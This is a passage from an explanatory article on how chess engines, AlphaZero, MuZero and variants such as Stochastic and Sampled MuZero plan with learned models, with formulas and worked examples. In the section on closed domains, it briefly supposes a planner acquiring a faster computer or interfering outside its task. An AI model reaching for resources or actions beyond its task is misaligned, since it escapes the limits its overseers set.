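# Learned-model search in stochastic, continuous and imperfect-information domains

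## How do chess engines, AlphaZero and MuZero plan, and what do they take for granted?

Learned-model search is a way for a computer program to choose actions by looking ahead through a branching set of possible futures. The program predicts those futures with a neural network that has learned from experience, whereas older programs used rules written by a programmer. The method grew out of computer chess and Go. Its standard example is MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2019 as a successor to AlphaZero, the program that had taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) two years earlier. Later algorithms have extended this kind of search to games with dice (Stochastic MuZero), tasks with too many actions to list (Sampled MuZero), settings where experience is scarce (EfficientZero) and poker (Student of Games, first released as Player of Games).

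Each of these later algorithms drops an assumption built into AlphaZero and MuZero. Explaining those assumptions requires three terms. A *planner* is any system that chooses an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several actions. A *simulator* is a program that implements the rules exactly and returns the next state for any state and action. A *learned model* is a neural network trained to predict the consequences of actions, which a planner uses instead of a simulator.

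### Game trees and minimax

A chess engine plans over a game tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position, and the branches stop where the game ends. A machine that could follow every branch to its end would play perfectly. Claude Shannon explained why no machine will do this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply make about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side makes some 10^120. At a million lines of play a second, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

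Engines therefore cut the tree off at some depth and estimate how good the positions at the cut are. Shannon proposed a formula for this estimate. White gets nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. White also loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Black's total, counted in the same way, is subtracted from White's. If White has given up a knight for a pawn and has five more legal moves than Black, the formula gives −3 + 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, a modest disadvantage.

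The engine carries these estimates back to the root by *minimax*. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of the three scores beneath it. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move worth +1, even if another move has a very high score somewhere beneath it. In deeper trees, the engine takes the maximum where White moves and the minimum where Black does.

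Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the engine knows that one White move guarantees +1. If it then finds one reply to another White move that scores −7, it can skip the remaining replies to that second move, because White will not play it. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. In the best case, it cuts the number of positions to examine to roughly the square root of the full number, which lets an engine look twice as deep with the same amount of computation (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). The size of the reduction depends on trying good moves first, and engine programmers have worked for decades on rules of thumb for ordering them.

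They put at least as much work into the evaluation. Shannon had noticed that his formula misleads in the middle of an exchange, where White may be a queen ahead for only one move. Later engines searched such sequences to the end before scoring a position, and their formulas grew to cover king safety, trapped pieces and much else. The top engines no longer rely on hand-written formulas. Stockfish, a free engine that has won every season of the main computer chess championship since 2020, dropped the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. Version 19, released in September 2026, scores positions with a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, which the Stockfish team had first rescored with a network from a rival engine, Leela. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search. The team reports that version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest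 hardware.

### AlphaZero: search guided by a network

The learned evaluation owes a good deal to AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero replaces the hand-written evaluation with a *value network*, which estimates how the game will turn out, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It also has a *policy network*, which assigns each move a probability of being the right one. In practice one network produces both outputs. Minimax searches the tree to a given depth, whereas AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows the tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on moves that look promising.

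MCTS runs a series of *search passes*, each going from the root down to a new leaf. During training, AlphaZero makes 800 passes before every move. (The papers call a pass a "simulation", which is easy to confuse with "simulator".) For every move in the tree, the search stores the number of passes through it (N), the average value those passes returned (Q), and the probability the policy network initially gave it (P, also called its *prior*).

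A pass begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search picks one move, goes to the position that follows, picks again, and continues until it steps off the part of the tree it has already built. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, write it in a form that amounts to

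$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

The sum runs over all the moves available in the position, and c sets how much weight the prior gets. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as probable and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks with every visit. In MuZero c is nearly constant, rising from 1.25 to only about 1.29 after 800 passes.

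In this example, a position has three possible moves after nine passes, with c = 1 and values from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The square root of 9 is 3, so the scores are as follows.

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

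The search selects B on the tenth pass, even though A has the best average and the best prior. B's single visit is weak evidence that it is worse, and the policy network gave it a reasonable prior. C's value of 0 is only the default for a move without visits, but its prior is too low for the search to select it yet.

The next step is expansion. When the pass takes a move that leads outside the tree, AlphaZero's simulator computes the new position from the rules of the game, and the search adds it to the tree. The network evaluates the position once, producing a value for it and a prior for each legal move. If the game is over at that position, the search uses the true result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

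In the last stage, backup, the search updates the average value of every move on the path to include the new one. Suppose the pass through B ends in a position worth 0.1. B now has two visits, its average drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and its score falls to about 0.57. A's score is now 0.71, so the next pass goes through A. If the new position had been worth 0.8, B's average would have risen to 0.6 and its score to about 0.92, and the search would have gone through B again.

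After the last pass, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than the average value because a move can have a high average by luck after one visit, but it gets hundreds of visits only if it keeps doing well. The search chooses the opponent's moves with the same formula, applied from the opponent's side, so strong replies get more visits and lower the average of the moves that allow them. As the number of passes approaches infinity, this kind of search converges to the minimax value.

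The network starts from random weights and learns entirely from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. Every position in those games provides two lessons: the final result z, and the proportions π in which the search distributed its visits. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy network's probabilities **p** towards the search's visit proportions, and the third discourages large weights. The second term makes the system improve itself. A search of 800 passes usually finds better moves than the network proposes unaided, so the network learns to propose those moves without searching, and the next search starts from better proposals.

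For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for playing and 64 more for training. AlphaZero then played 100 games against the Stockfish of the day, winning 28 and drawing the rest. The conditions were open to criticism because the engines had one minute a move and Stockfish had a small memory. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported another 1,000 games, with longer time controls and the processor count used in the engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, examining about 60 thousand positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

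Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging over many positions might suit a neural network because it tends to cancel the network's occasional large errors, whereas minimax picks the extreme score and so carries the largest error to the root. The argument is plausible, but results in chess have not shown it to be a reason to prefer MCTS. Stockfish now combines minimax with a neural network and has repeatedly beaten Leela, which searches the way AlphaZero does, in championship finals. The learned evaluation seems to have mattered more than the choice of search.

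### MuZero: search without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise when the game is over. MuZero's search is nearly the same, but it doesn't use the rules for any of these. Its tree consists of *hidden states* (lists of numbers that a neural network produces) rather than board positions.

Three functions do the work. The *representation function* h turns what the program has observed so far, such as the recent board positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into the hidden state at the root. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns the next hidden state together with the immediate reward, meaning any points scored on that step. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.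 In symbols, with k counting imagined steps ahead:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

During a search pass, MuZero calls its learned dynamics function g where AlphaZero would call its simulator. It does not check whether moves inside the tree are legal, because the network soon stops proposing moves that never occur in its training games. It also does not check whether the game has ended, so a pass can continue beyond checkmate. The network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

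Schrittwieser and colleagues train the three functions together. They take a stored game, pick a moment t in it, and encode the observations up to that moment with h. Then they feed g the five actions that the program really took next, one after another, and compare the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) \Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

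The predicted reward should match the observed reward u, and the predicted policy should match the visit proportions π from the search at that later moment. The predicted value should match a target z, which in board games is the final result. In video games, where an episode can last half an hour, z is the points scored over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the points that would follow.

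This loss doesn't compare hidden states with the board or the screen, so the network can encode the situation in any way that gets rewards, values and policies right, and discard the rest. For example, the hidden state can omit video game scenery that has no effect on the score, and it can be the same for two chess positions that call for the same play and have the same prospects. The network therefore doesn't have to predict every pixel, a requirement that had hampered earlier attempts at planning with learned models. However, the model comes with no guarantee beyond the quantities it was trained on, and experiments are needed to determine whether it stays accurate deep in a search.

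MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, and it outscored the best previous program in 42 of them. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. But it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long run of correct moves. To find out what the search contributed, the researchers kept the network but replaced the training method with Q-learning, a standard technique that doesn't use search. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, the altered program learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

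MuZero still gets the list of legal moves from the environment at the root of the tree, which is the real position, so DeepMind's description of it as having no knowledge of the rules is slightly inaccurate. But MuZero cannot query the environment about positions it has not reached.

### The four assumptions

Both programs depend on their games having certain properties, and four of these are the ones that later algorithms set out to remove.

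Chess engines, AlphaZero and MuZero assume **deterministic outcomes**, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. An opponent's reply fits this assumption because it is a choice, and the search tree has branches for it. Dice rolls and a wheel that slips on wet ground violate it. MuZero's dynamics function returns exactly one hidden state for each action, so it cannot represent a second possible outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for future work. The Atari games they used were also deterministic, so the testers had to start each episode with a random number of idle steps to get any variety.

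**The list of actions is short** enough for the policy network to give every action its own output and for the search to compare all of them at every step. Atari needs 18 outputs, Go 362, chess 4,672 and shogi 11,259. The chess outputs cover every way any piece might move from any square, although only about 30 moves are legal in a typical position. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so its actions can't all be listed. A robot arm with several joints has a range of settings for each one, and the number of combinations multiplies with each joint.

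**Perfect information** means that each player knows everything about the current state that affects what can happen next. The board alone doesn't always show this, since the right to castle depends on earlier moves, so Shannon counted such facts as part of the position, and AlphaZero receives them as inputs. Poker lacks perfect information, and so does Kriegspiel, which Shannon used as a contrast, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. When there is no chance and nothing is hidden, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under best play, whatever the players believe and however they reached it. This is why it makes sense for Shannon's formula or a value network to give each position a single number. Schrittwieser and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not directly address games like poker.

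AlphaZero relies on **unlimited simulation** both when choosing a move and during training. To choose a move, it uses an exact simulator to try one, see the result, go back and try another, hundreds of times. During training, it plays millions of real games and loses many of them, with electricity as the only cost.

MuZero chooses moves using a learned model instead of a simulator, but it needs an enormous amount of real play to learn that model. For each board game, 1,000 chips were used only to generate games. For each Atari game, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A video game can run far faster than normal, in thousands of copies at once, and a crash in it breaks nothing. Experience with a physical robot or in a hospital can't be gathered this way.

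### Three conditions that usually go unstated

The research papers discuss those four assumptions openly, because they stood in the way of new applications. Three other conditions get much less attention.

The rules of the game define the goal exactly. They assign −1, 0 or +1 at the end of a chess game, and in Atari the goal is the score on the screen. Nobody had to work out what a good result would be or write a formula to stand in for it. One of Shannon's reasons for starting with chess, in 1950, was that both the moves and the aim, checkmate, were "sharply defined". Few of the problems he hoped to reach by way of chess, which included military decisions and the orchestration of melodies, have such a clearly defined goal.

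The program outputs only moves. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and picks from the rest. However strong its search becomes, it has no output that would distract the opponent, stop the clock or acquire a faster computer, and its search tree contains no futures in which these things happen. Stockfish 19 also restricts its inputs, reporting an error and shutting down when it receives an invalid position or command. This kind of setting is a *closed domain*, meaning that its states, actions and goal are fixed in advance and include nothing outside the task. This is relevant to why such strong planners have been safe to run.

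These programs also assume that every episode ends. Chess has a rule that ends games after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and Shannon needed it to show that the game tree is finite. AlphaZero's designers added a length limit and scored chess and shogi games that exceeded it as draws, while MuZero's Atari games stopped after 30 minutes. Training gets its most reliable evidence from these endings, since in board games the result z exists only once the game is over. No advantage carries over to the next game. A program that finishes one chess game a queen ahead starts the next with the same sixteen pieces as its opponent, so it gains nothing by building up a position beyond what the current game requires.

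## How does Stochastic MuZero plan when outcomes are random?

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single hidden state for each action, so in a game with dice that state has to represent every possible roll. The search then has to pick the next action without knowing which roll came up. This is a problem even when the planner only maximizes average reward and the network has learned the average well from many rolls.

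### Why a deterministic model overrates gambles

Suppose a player can take a certain reward of 0.5 or gamble. The gamble leads with equal chance to a good state, with a reward of +1, or a bad state, with a reward of −1. The player then presses L or R, which doesn't affect the reward. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the player should take the 0.5. Suppose also that in every recorded game, the player pressed L in the good state and R in the bad one.

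In the training data, "gamble, L" always gave a reward of +1 and "gamble, R" always gave −1, so a model that receives only the actions learns to predict both rewards perfectly. A planner that uses this model assigns a value of +1 to gambling and then pressing L, so it turns down the sure 0.5. But past players pressed L because the state was already good, and pressing L doesn't make it good.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this error to *confounding*, which occurs when something the model cannot see influences both the action and the outcome. They mention a medical version, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes patients healthier. Write $s_1$ for the state after the first action $a_0$, and π for the policy that produced the records. The model learns

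$$p(r \mid s_0, a_0, a_1) = \sum_{s_1} \frac{p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1' \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}\; p(r \mid s_1, a_1)$$

The fraction is the probability of $s_1$ given that the player went on to choose $a_1$. In the gamble, π(L | good) is 1 and π(L | bad) is 0, so the fraction gives the good state a probability of 1 whenever the second action is L. A planner sets its own actions, and its choice of L carries no information about the state. It therefore needs the simpler sum

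$$p(r \mid s_0, \mathrm{do}(a_0), \mathrm{do}(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\, p(r \mid s_1, a_1)$$

which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The test case in the paper has a walker who can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where the walker meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chance. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives -0.5, and running away gives 0. A visitor who hugs the teddy bear and runs from the grizzly gets 0.5 on average, which is less than the reward for staying at home. But if the model learned from visitors who behaved sensibly, it predicts almost 1 for "visit, then hug". Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and calculated what a model would learn from each. The better the policy, the more the model overestimated what a planner could achieve, which is a problem for a system whose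 policy is supposed to keep improving.

Correcting the probabilities fixes only part of the problem. The second formula gives 0.25 for always hugging and 0 for always running, but a visitor who looks at the bear first can get 0.5. To find that plan, the search needs a tree with a separate node for each bear.

MuZero handled random environments better than this analysis suggests, and Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees to find out why. The value network's estimate immediately after the risky action is correct, because no later action has revealed the outcome yet. This estimate makes the search less likely to go further down the branch. The policy network also helps when the misleading second action is not the most probable one, so MuZero had less trouble when teddy bears were rarer than grizzlies. MCTS also averages all the values it finds below a move, so the correct first estimate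 still affects the average until the search has passed through that move many times.

In the gamble, the first pass returns the correct value, 0. If the next six passes go through R once and L five times, the average becomes (0 − 1 + 5)/7, or about 0.57. That exceeds the sure 0.5, so a longer search switches from the right choice to the gamble. Exhaustive search showed the same pattern in the forest, where the faulty model caused the planner to choose wrongly at depths of three or more.

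The error also appeared outside toy problems. In a small version of *Pac-Man* with randomly moving ghosts, planners using the action-only model scored visibly lower than planners using a corrected one, though both models had trained on data from the same policy. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the action-only model predicted food too often, while the corrected model predicted it about half the time. The corrected model had an extra input, such as the action the policy intended before random exploration, which carries information about the state the policy had seen.

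### Afterstates and chance nodes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which gives the model information about the random event. The algorithm splits each step into a part that the action determines and a part that chance determines. The *afterstate* is the situation after the action and before the random event.

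In the puzzle game 2048, for example, the player slides numbered tiles across a 4×4 grid. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile of twice the value, and the player scores that many points. After the slide, the game puts a new tile on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. The afterstate is the grid after the slide and before the new tile appears. In backgammon, it is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice.

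The search tree alternates between two kinds of node. At a *decision node*, the search picks an action with the PUCT formula, as MuZero does. At a *chance node*, which represents an afterstate, it samples an outcome from the model's predicted probabilities. Using PUCT there as well would favour lucky outcomes, whereas sampling makes the average over many passes approach the expected value.

With this tree, the gamble leads to a chance node with two outcomes, each with probability 0.5. Both L and R are worth +1 below the good outcome and −1 below the bad one. About half the passes go each way, so the gamble's average value settles near 0 and the search chooses the guaranteed 0.5. In the forest, each bear has its own decision node, so the search can find the plan to hug one and run from the other. It correctly values that plan at 0.5 and chooses staying at home.

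MuZero's representation function h and prediction function f stay as they were. Stochastic MuZero adds two functions, φ and ψ, and changes the inputs of the dynamics function g:

$$as^k = \varphi(s^k, a^k) \qquad \sigma^k, Q^k = \psi(as^k) \qquad s^{k+1}, r^{k+1} = g(as^k, c^{k+1})$$

The *afterstate dynamics function* φ takes a hidden state and an action and returns the afterstate. The *afterstate prediction function* ψ returns σ, the probabilities of the chance outcomes, and Q, an estimate of the afterstate's value. The dynamics function g then takes the afterstate and one outcome c, and returns the next hidden state and the reward.

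Each pass still adds one node to the tree. If the new node is a chance node, the search computes it with φ and ψ and backs up Q. If it is a decision node, the search uses g and f and backs up the ordinary value. The same number of passes reaches fewer moves ahead, because each move now takes two levels of the tree instead of one and the passes must be divided among the outcomes as well as the actions.

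### How the model learns what chance can do

Stochastic MuZero learns from records of observations, actions and rewards, which don't label random events such as "a 4 appeared in the corner". During training, an additional network, the *encoder*, converts the next observation into a chance code. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022), which Schrittwieser posted under the username Mononofu, sets the number of codes at 32 for all experiments. Each code is a *one-hot* vector, a list of 32 numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The model rounds the encoder's raw output to the nearest of these vectors.

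This is a variant of the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). A standard VQ-VAE compresses an image into codes from a learned list, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from them. Stochastic MuZero has a fixed list and no decoder, so its codes don't have to describe the whole observation. A code is useful if it helps g produce a hidden state that gives the right rewards, values and policies. The codes can therefore leave out random events that don't affect play, just as MuZero's hidden states can leave out scenery.

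The encoder needs the next observation, which doesn't exist yet when the program is choosing a move, so the search draws codes from σ instead. For the gamble, the encoder might assign code 7 to the good state and code 12 to the bad one, and ψ would learn to give each a probability of about 0.5. The model then has separate hidden states for the two cases. It still needs some records of the player pressing L in the bad state to predict the result reliably, and random exploration during self-play provides them.

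Training adds the following *chance loss* to MuZero's loss, with K set to five steps. A blog post by Schrittwieser (2022), also titled *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, gives the formula:

$$L^{\text{chance}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} l^{Q}(z_{t+k}, Q^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} l^{\sigma}(c_{t+k+1}, \sigma^k) + \beta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert c_{t+k+1} - c^{e}_{t+k+1} \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the afterstate's value Q towards z, the target that MuZero uses for the state before the action. Because the afterstate includes the effect of the action, Q estimates how good that action was.

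The second term penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that its prediction σ assigned to c, the code the encoder produced. For the gamble, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 every time. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.11 when the favoured outcome occurs and 2.30 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.20. The true probabilities give the lowest average penalty, so the model learns them if training goes well.

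In the third term, $c^e$ is the encoder's output before rounding. This term, weighted by β, keeps the output close to the one-hot code so that rounding changes it little. Gradients can't pass through rounding directly because the rounded value changes in jumps. The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by passing the gradient back to the encoder as if there had been no rounding.

Thirty-two codes are enough for these games. A 2048 grid has at most 15 empty cells after a slide, and each can receive either of two tiles, so there are at most 30 outcomes. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls. In an environment with thousands of relevant outcomes, different events would have to share a code, and the model would again average over the events within each code.

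### Results on 2048, backgammon and Go

For 2048, DeepMind ran 1,000 copies of the program to generate games, with 100 search passes before each move, and trained the network for 20 million steps. Stochastic MuZero averaged roughly 510,000 points (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). According to Schrittwieser's post, it strongly outperformed MuZero. DeepMind also compared it with a version of AlphaZero that had a perfect simulator of the game. Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022), a news summary of the paper, describes its performance as similar to AlphaZero's or better. Learning the odds from experience therefore seems to have worked about as well as knowing them.

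Stochastic MuZero's 2048 score may have been a record, but only briefly. Guei built a program that averaged 625,377 points and made a 32,768 tile in 72% of its games. It evaluates positions with large lookup tables of tile patterns instead of a deep network, and it searches with the exact rules, averaging over every possible new tile. In a game as small as 2048, a specialised program with a simulator can still beat a general program that doesn't have one.

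*LightZero* (2023), an independent benchmark of MCTS algorithms, was also less favourable to Stochastic MuZero. It compared the algorithm with MuZero on two versions of 2048 with different amounts of chance. Stochastic MuZero was only marginally ahead, and it performed less well as the randomness increased. The features that Rezende and colleagues found in MuZero's search may explain part of the narrow gap, since they help a deterministic model cope with a random game. Other implementations of Stochastic MuZero don't automatically reproduce the large advantage that DeepMind reported.

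In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero played against GNU Backgammon (GNUbg), a free program, at its Grandmaster setting. They played single games without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. GNUbg looks three moves ahead. With an average of 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls between one move and the next, this comes to 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million positions. Stochastic MuZero trained with 1,600 passes a move, each of which adds one node to the tree. It played better than GNUbg with a far smaller search, and Schrittwieser reports in his post that it kept getting stronger with more passes. This is good evidence that the learned model stays accurate enough for deeper search to improve play, at least in a game with a modest number of well-defined random events.

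Go has no randomness, so it was a test of whether the extra machinery does any harm. Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero there. The researchers also inspected the chance probabilities that the model had learned. In Go, a single outcome had all the probability. In backgammon, the probability was spread over 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice (six doubles and 15 mixed pairs), even though the model had been given no description of the dice.

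### Can hidden information count as randomness?

Antonoglou and colleagues present their method as useful beyond dice, including in environments that the program can only partly observe and in ones so complicated that they look random to a program with limited capacity. In his post, Schrittwieser gives hidden cards and the "fog of war" in strategy games as examples, and says that Stochastic MuZero can handle all of these domains.

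The claim holds when chance alone determines the hidden fact. The next card in a shuffled deck is like an unrolled die, because its value doesn't depend on anyone's plans. An opponent's hand is different, because the opponent knows it and acts on it. Suppose 90% of large bets in the training games came from strong hands. After a large bet, the model's chance node then assigns a probability of 0.9 to a strong hand, and the planner folds. An opponent who notices this can start to bluff and win the pot each time. The 0.9 estimate becomes wrong because the planner relied on it.

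The opponent also draws conclusions from the planner's bets. If the planner bets only when it holds strong cards, a careful opponent will fold to every bet, and the strong cards will earn almost nothing. A bet's value therefore depends on how often the planner would have made it with other hands. A search tree that starts from the cards the planner holds has no branches for those other hands. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), which introduced the poker program ReBeL, had already concluded that AlphaZero-style algorithms cannot handle such games. Adding chance nodes doesn't solve the problem, which requires reasoning about equilibrium strategies.

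DeepMind's own poker experiment relied on more than chance nodes. The pseudocode's settings for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game with six cards, run Stochastic MuZero inside a procedure called *neural fictitious self-play*. A second network learns the average of the strategies that the search has produced during training, and each player follows that average in about 90% of games. Stochastic MuZero is used to find the best reply to it. An average over a long history changes slowly, so in the short term the opponent's hidden hand behaves much like a die roll. The averaging, which happens outside the search, keeps the overall strategy balanced.

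*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021), the direct precursor to Stochastic MuZero, also treated an opponent as chance. It compressed the environment's responses into discrete codes and ran MCTS over both the program's actions and these codes. In chess, with the opponent treated as part of the environment, the program clearly beat an offline version of MuZero, which learned from a fixed collection of games. The paper also applied the method to DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments in which much of the scene is out of view. One model learned the codes and a second learned to predict them, whereas Stochastic MuZero trains all its parts together.

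The chess test shows that codes can represent an opponent's replies, which are much more complex than a dice roll. But a chance node weights each reply by how often players make it, while minimax assumes the strongest reply. The planner can therefore choose a trap that most opponents would fall into, even if a strong opponent would refute it.

### Cheaper training and later uses

Running a hundred search passes before every training move takes a lot of compute, but AlphaZero-style training breaks down if the number is cut without other changes. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, point out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network when the search doesn't visit every action at the root. With three passes, for example, the visit proportions give very little information about which move is best.

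Gumbel MuZero first samples a few candidate actions without repeats, favoring those the policy network scores higher, by adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to each action's score and keeping the actions with the highest totals. If there are many search passes, it divides them among the candidates in rounds and drops the weaker ones after each round. It chooses among the remaining candidates by combining each one's noisy score with the value found by the search. Training uses the search values instead of visit counts, with an estimate filled in for any action the search didn't try.

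Guei combined this procedure at the root with Stochastic MuZero's chance nodes in the rest of the tree. On 2048, the combined algorithm learned well with only two passes a move, while plain Stochastic MuZero learned nothing with two to four, made some progress with 16, and caught up at 50. The best version trained with three passes a move and averaged 394,645 points when tested with 50. Its score was about three-quarters of DeepMind's, with 3% as much search per training move.

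The combined algorithm did worse when trained with 16 or 50 search passes than with two to four, the opposite of what one would expect from chess or Go. Guei saw a similar decline when training lookup tables with MCTS. He suspects that the randomness of 2048 is the cause but hasn't confirmed it.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, a close relative of Stochastic MuZero, to find out which rules make a puzzle game hard. The player places blocks on an 8×8 grid and scores a point for each completed line, and a random new block replaces each one used. The whole study ran on one machine with four GeForce 1080 Ti graphics cards, which were already old.

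Under the classic rules, the player chooses among three blocks each turn, and the program averaged 6,544 points, close to the 6,750 at which the researchers ended the game. It averaged 4,126 with two blocks to choose from and only 39 with one. Showing the player upcoming blocks raised scores, but less than offering a larger choice did. Adding new five-square shapes lowered scores, the T-shaped one most of all. Blocks arrive at random under all of these rules, but the one-block game is much harder because the player must place whatever comes, so even a planner that knows the odds has few ways to prepare for a bad draw.

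## How does Sampled MuZero search when there are too many actions to list?

Stochastic MuZero still gives every action its own output in the policy network and its own branch in the tree. This works for the four slides in 2048 but not for a robot's joints, which can turn to any angle. Even if each angle is rounded to one of five settings, a simulated human body with 21 joints has 5^21 possible actions, or about 477 trillion, and a search of 50 passes can try almost none of them.

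### Drawing a few actions and correcting for the draw

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which searches a small random sample of the actions. Whenever the search adds a node to the tree, it draws K actions from a *proposal distribution* β, and only those actions become branches. The rest works as in MuZero, including the deterministic learned model. In the robot-control experiments, K was usually 20, with 50 search passes per move.

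The policy network proposes the actions, so the search uses its few branches for plausible ones. In the main control experiments, the network gives each joint its own probabilities for seven settings, so 21 joints need 147 outputs rather than one for every combination of joint angles. The program then draws one setting per joint to form an action. At the root, it also mixes in random noise so that actions the network rates as unlikely are sometimes drawn. The designers still fix the number of joints and their limits, but they don't list the possible actions as chess programmers could, and the lack of a list matters for safety.

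The result of such a search depends on which actions happened to come up, so Hubert and colleagues worked out how to correct for the draw. They start from the idea of a *policy improvement operator*, a procedure that takes a policy π and returns a better one, written $\mathcal{I}\pi$. In MuZero the search does this job: the policy network's probabilities go in, and the visit proportions come out. The correction applies to operators of the form

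$$\mathcal{I}\pi(a|s) = f(s, a, Z(s))$$

where Z(s) is a single number for each state that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's new probability depends on the other actions only through Z, so a program can apply f to a handful of actions and recompute Z for that handful. Write $\hat\beta(a|s)$ for the share of the K draws that landed on action a. The *sampled policy improvement operator* is then

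$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}_\beta\pi(a|s) = \frac{\hat\beta(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}\, f(s, a, \hat Z_\beta(s))$$

The fraction is the action's frequency in the sample divided by its probability under β. Unsampled actions get zero, and $\hat Z_\beta$ rescales the others.

Hubert and colleagues proved that this operator approaches the full one as K grows. Take any quantity X that depends on the action, such as the reward that follows it. For large K, its average under the sampled operator is roughly normally distributed around the correct average:

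$$\sum_a \hat{\mathcal{I}}_\beta\pi(a|s)\,X(s,a) \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{I}\pi}[X|s],\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

The typical error is σ/√K, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The number of possible actions doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the method might work with 477 trillion of them. That number can still affect the error through σ, which is large when β gives low probability to actions that are likely under the improved policy. The theorem describes the limit as K goes to infinity, so we can infer little from it about K = 20.

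### Why the search needs a corrected prior

A program could search the sampled actions with the policy network's original probabilities and multiply the visit proportions by $\hat\beta/\beta$ afterwards. Hubert and colleagues warn that this may be unstable, because visit counts are coarse and the division magnifies their rounding. They put the correction into the prior instead, before the search starts:

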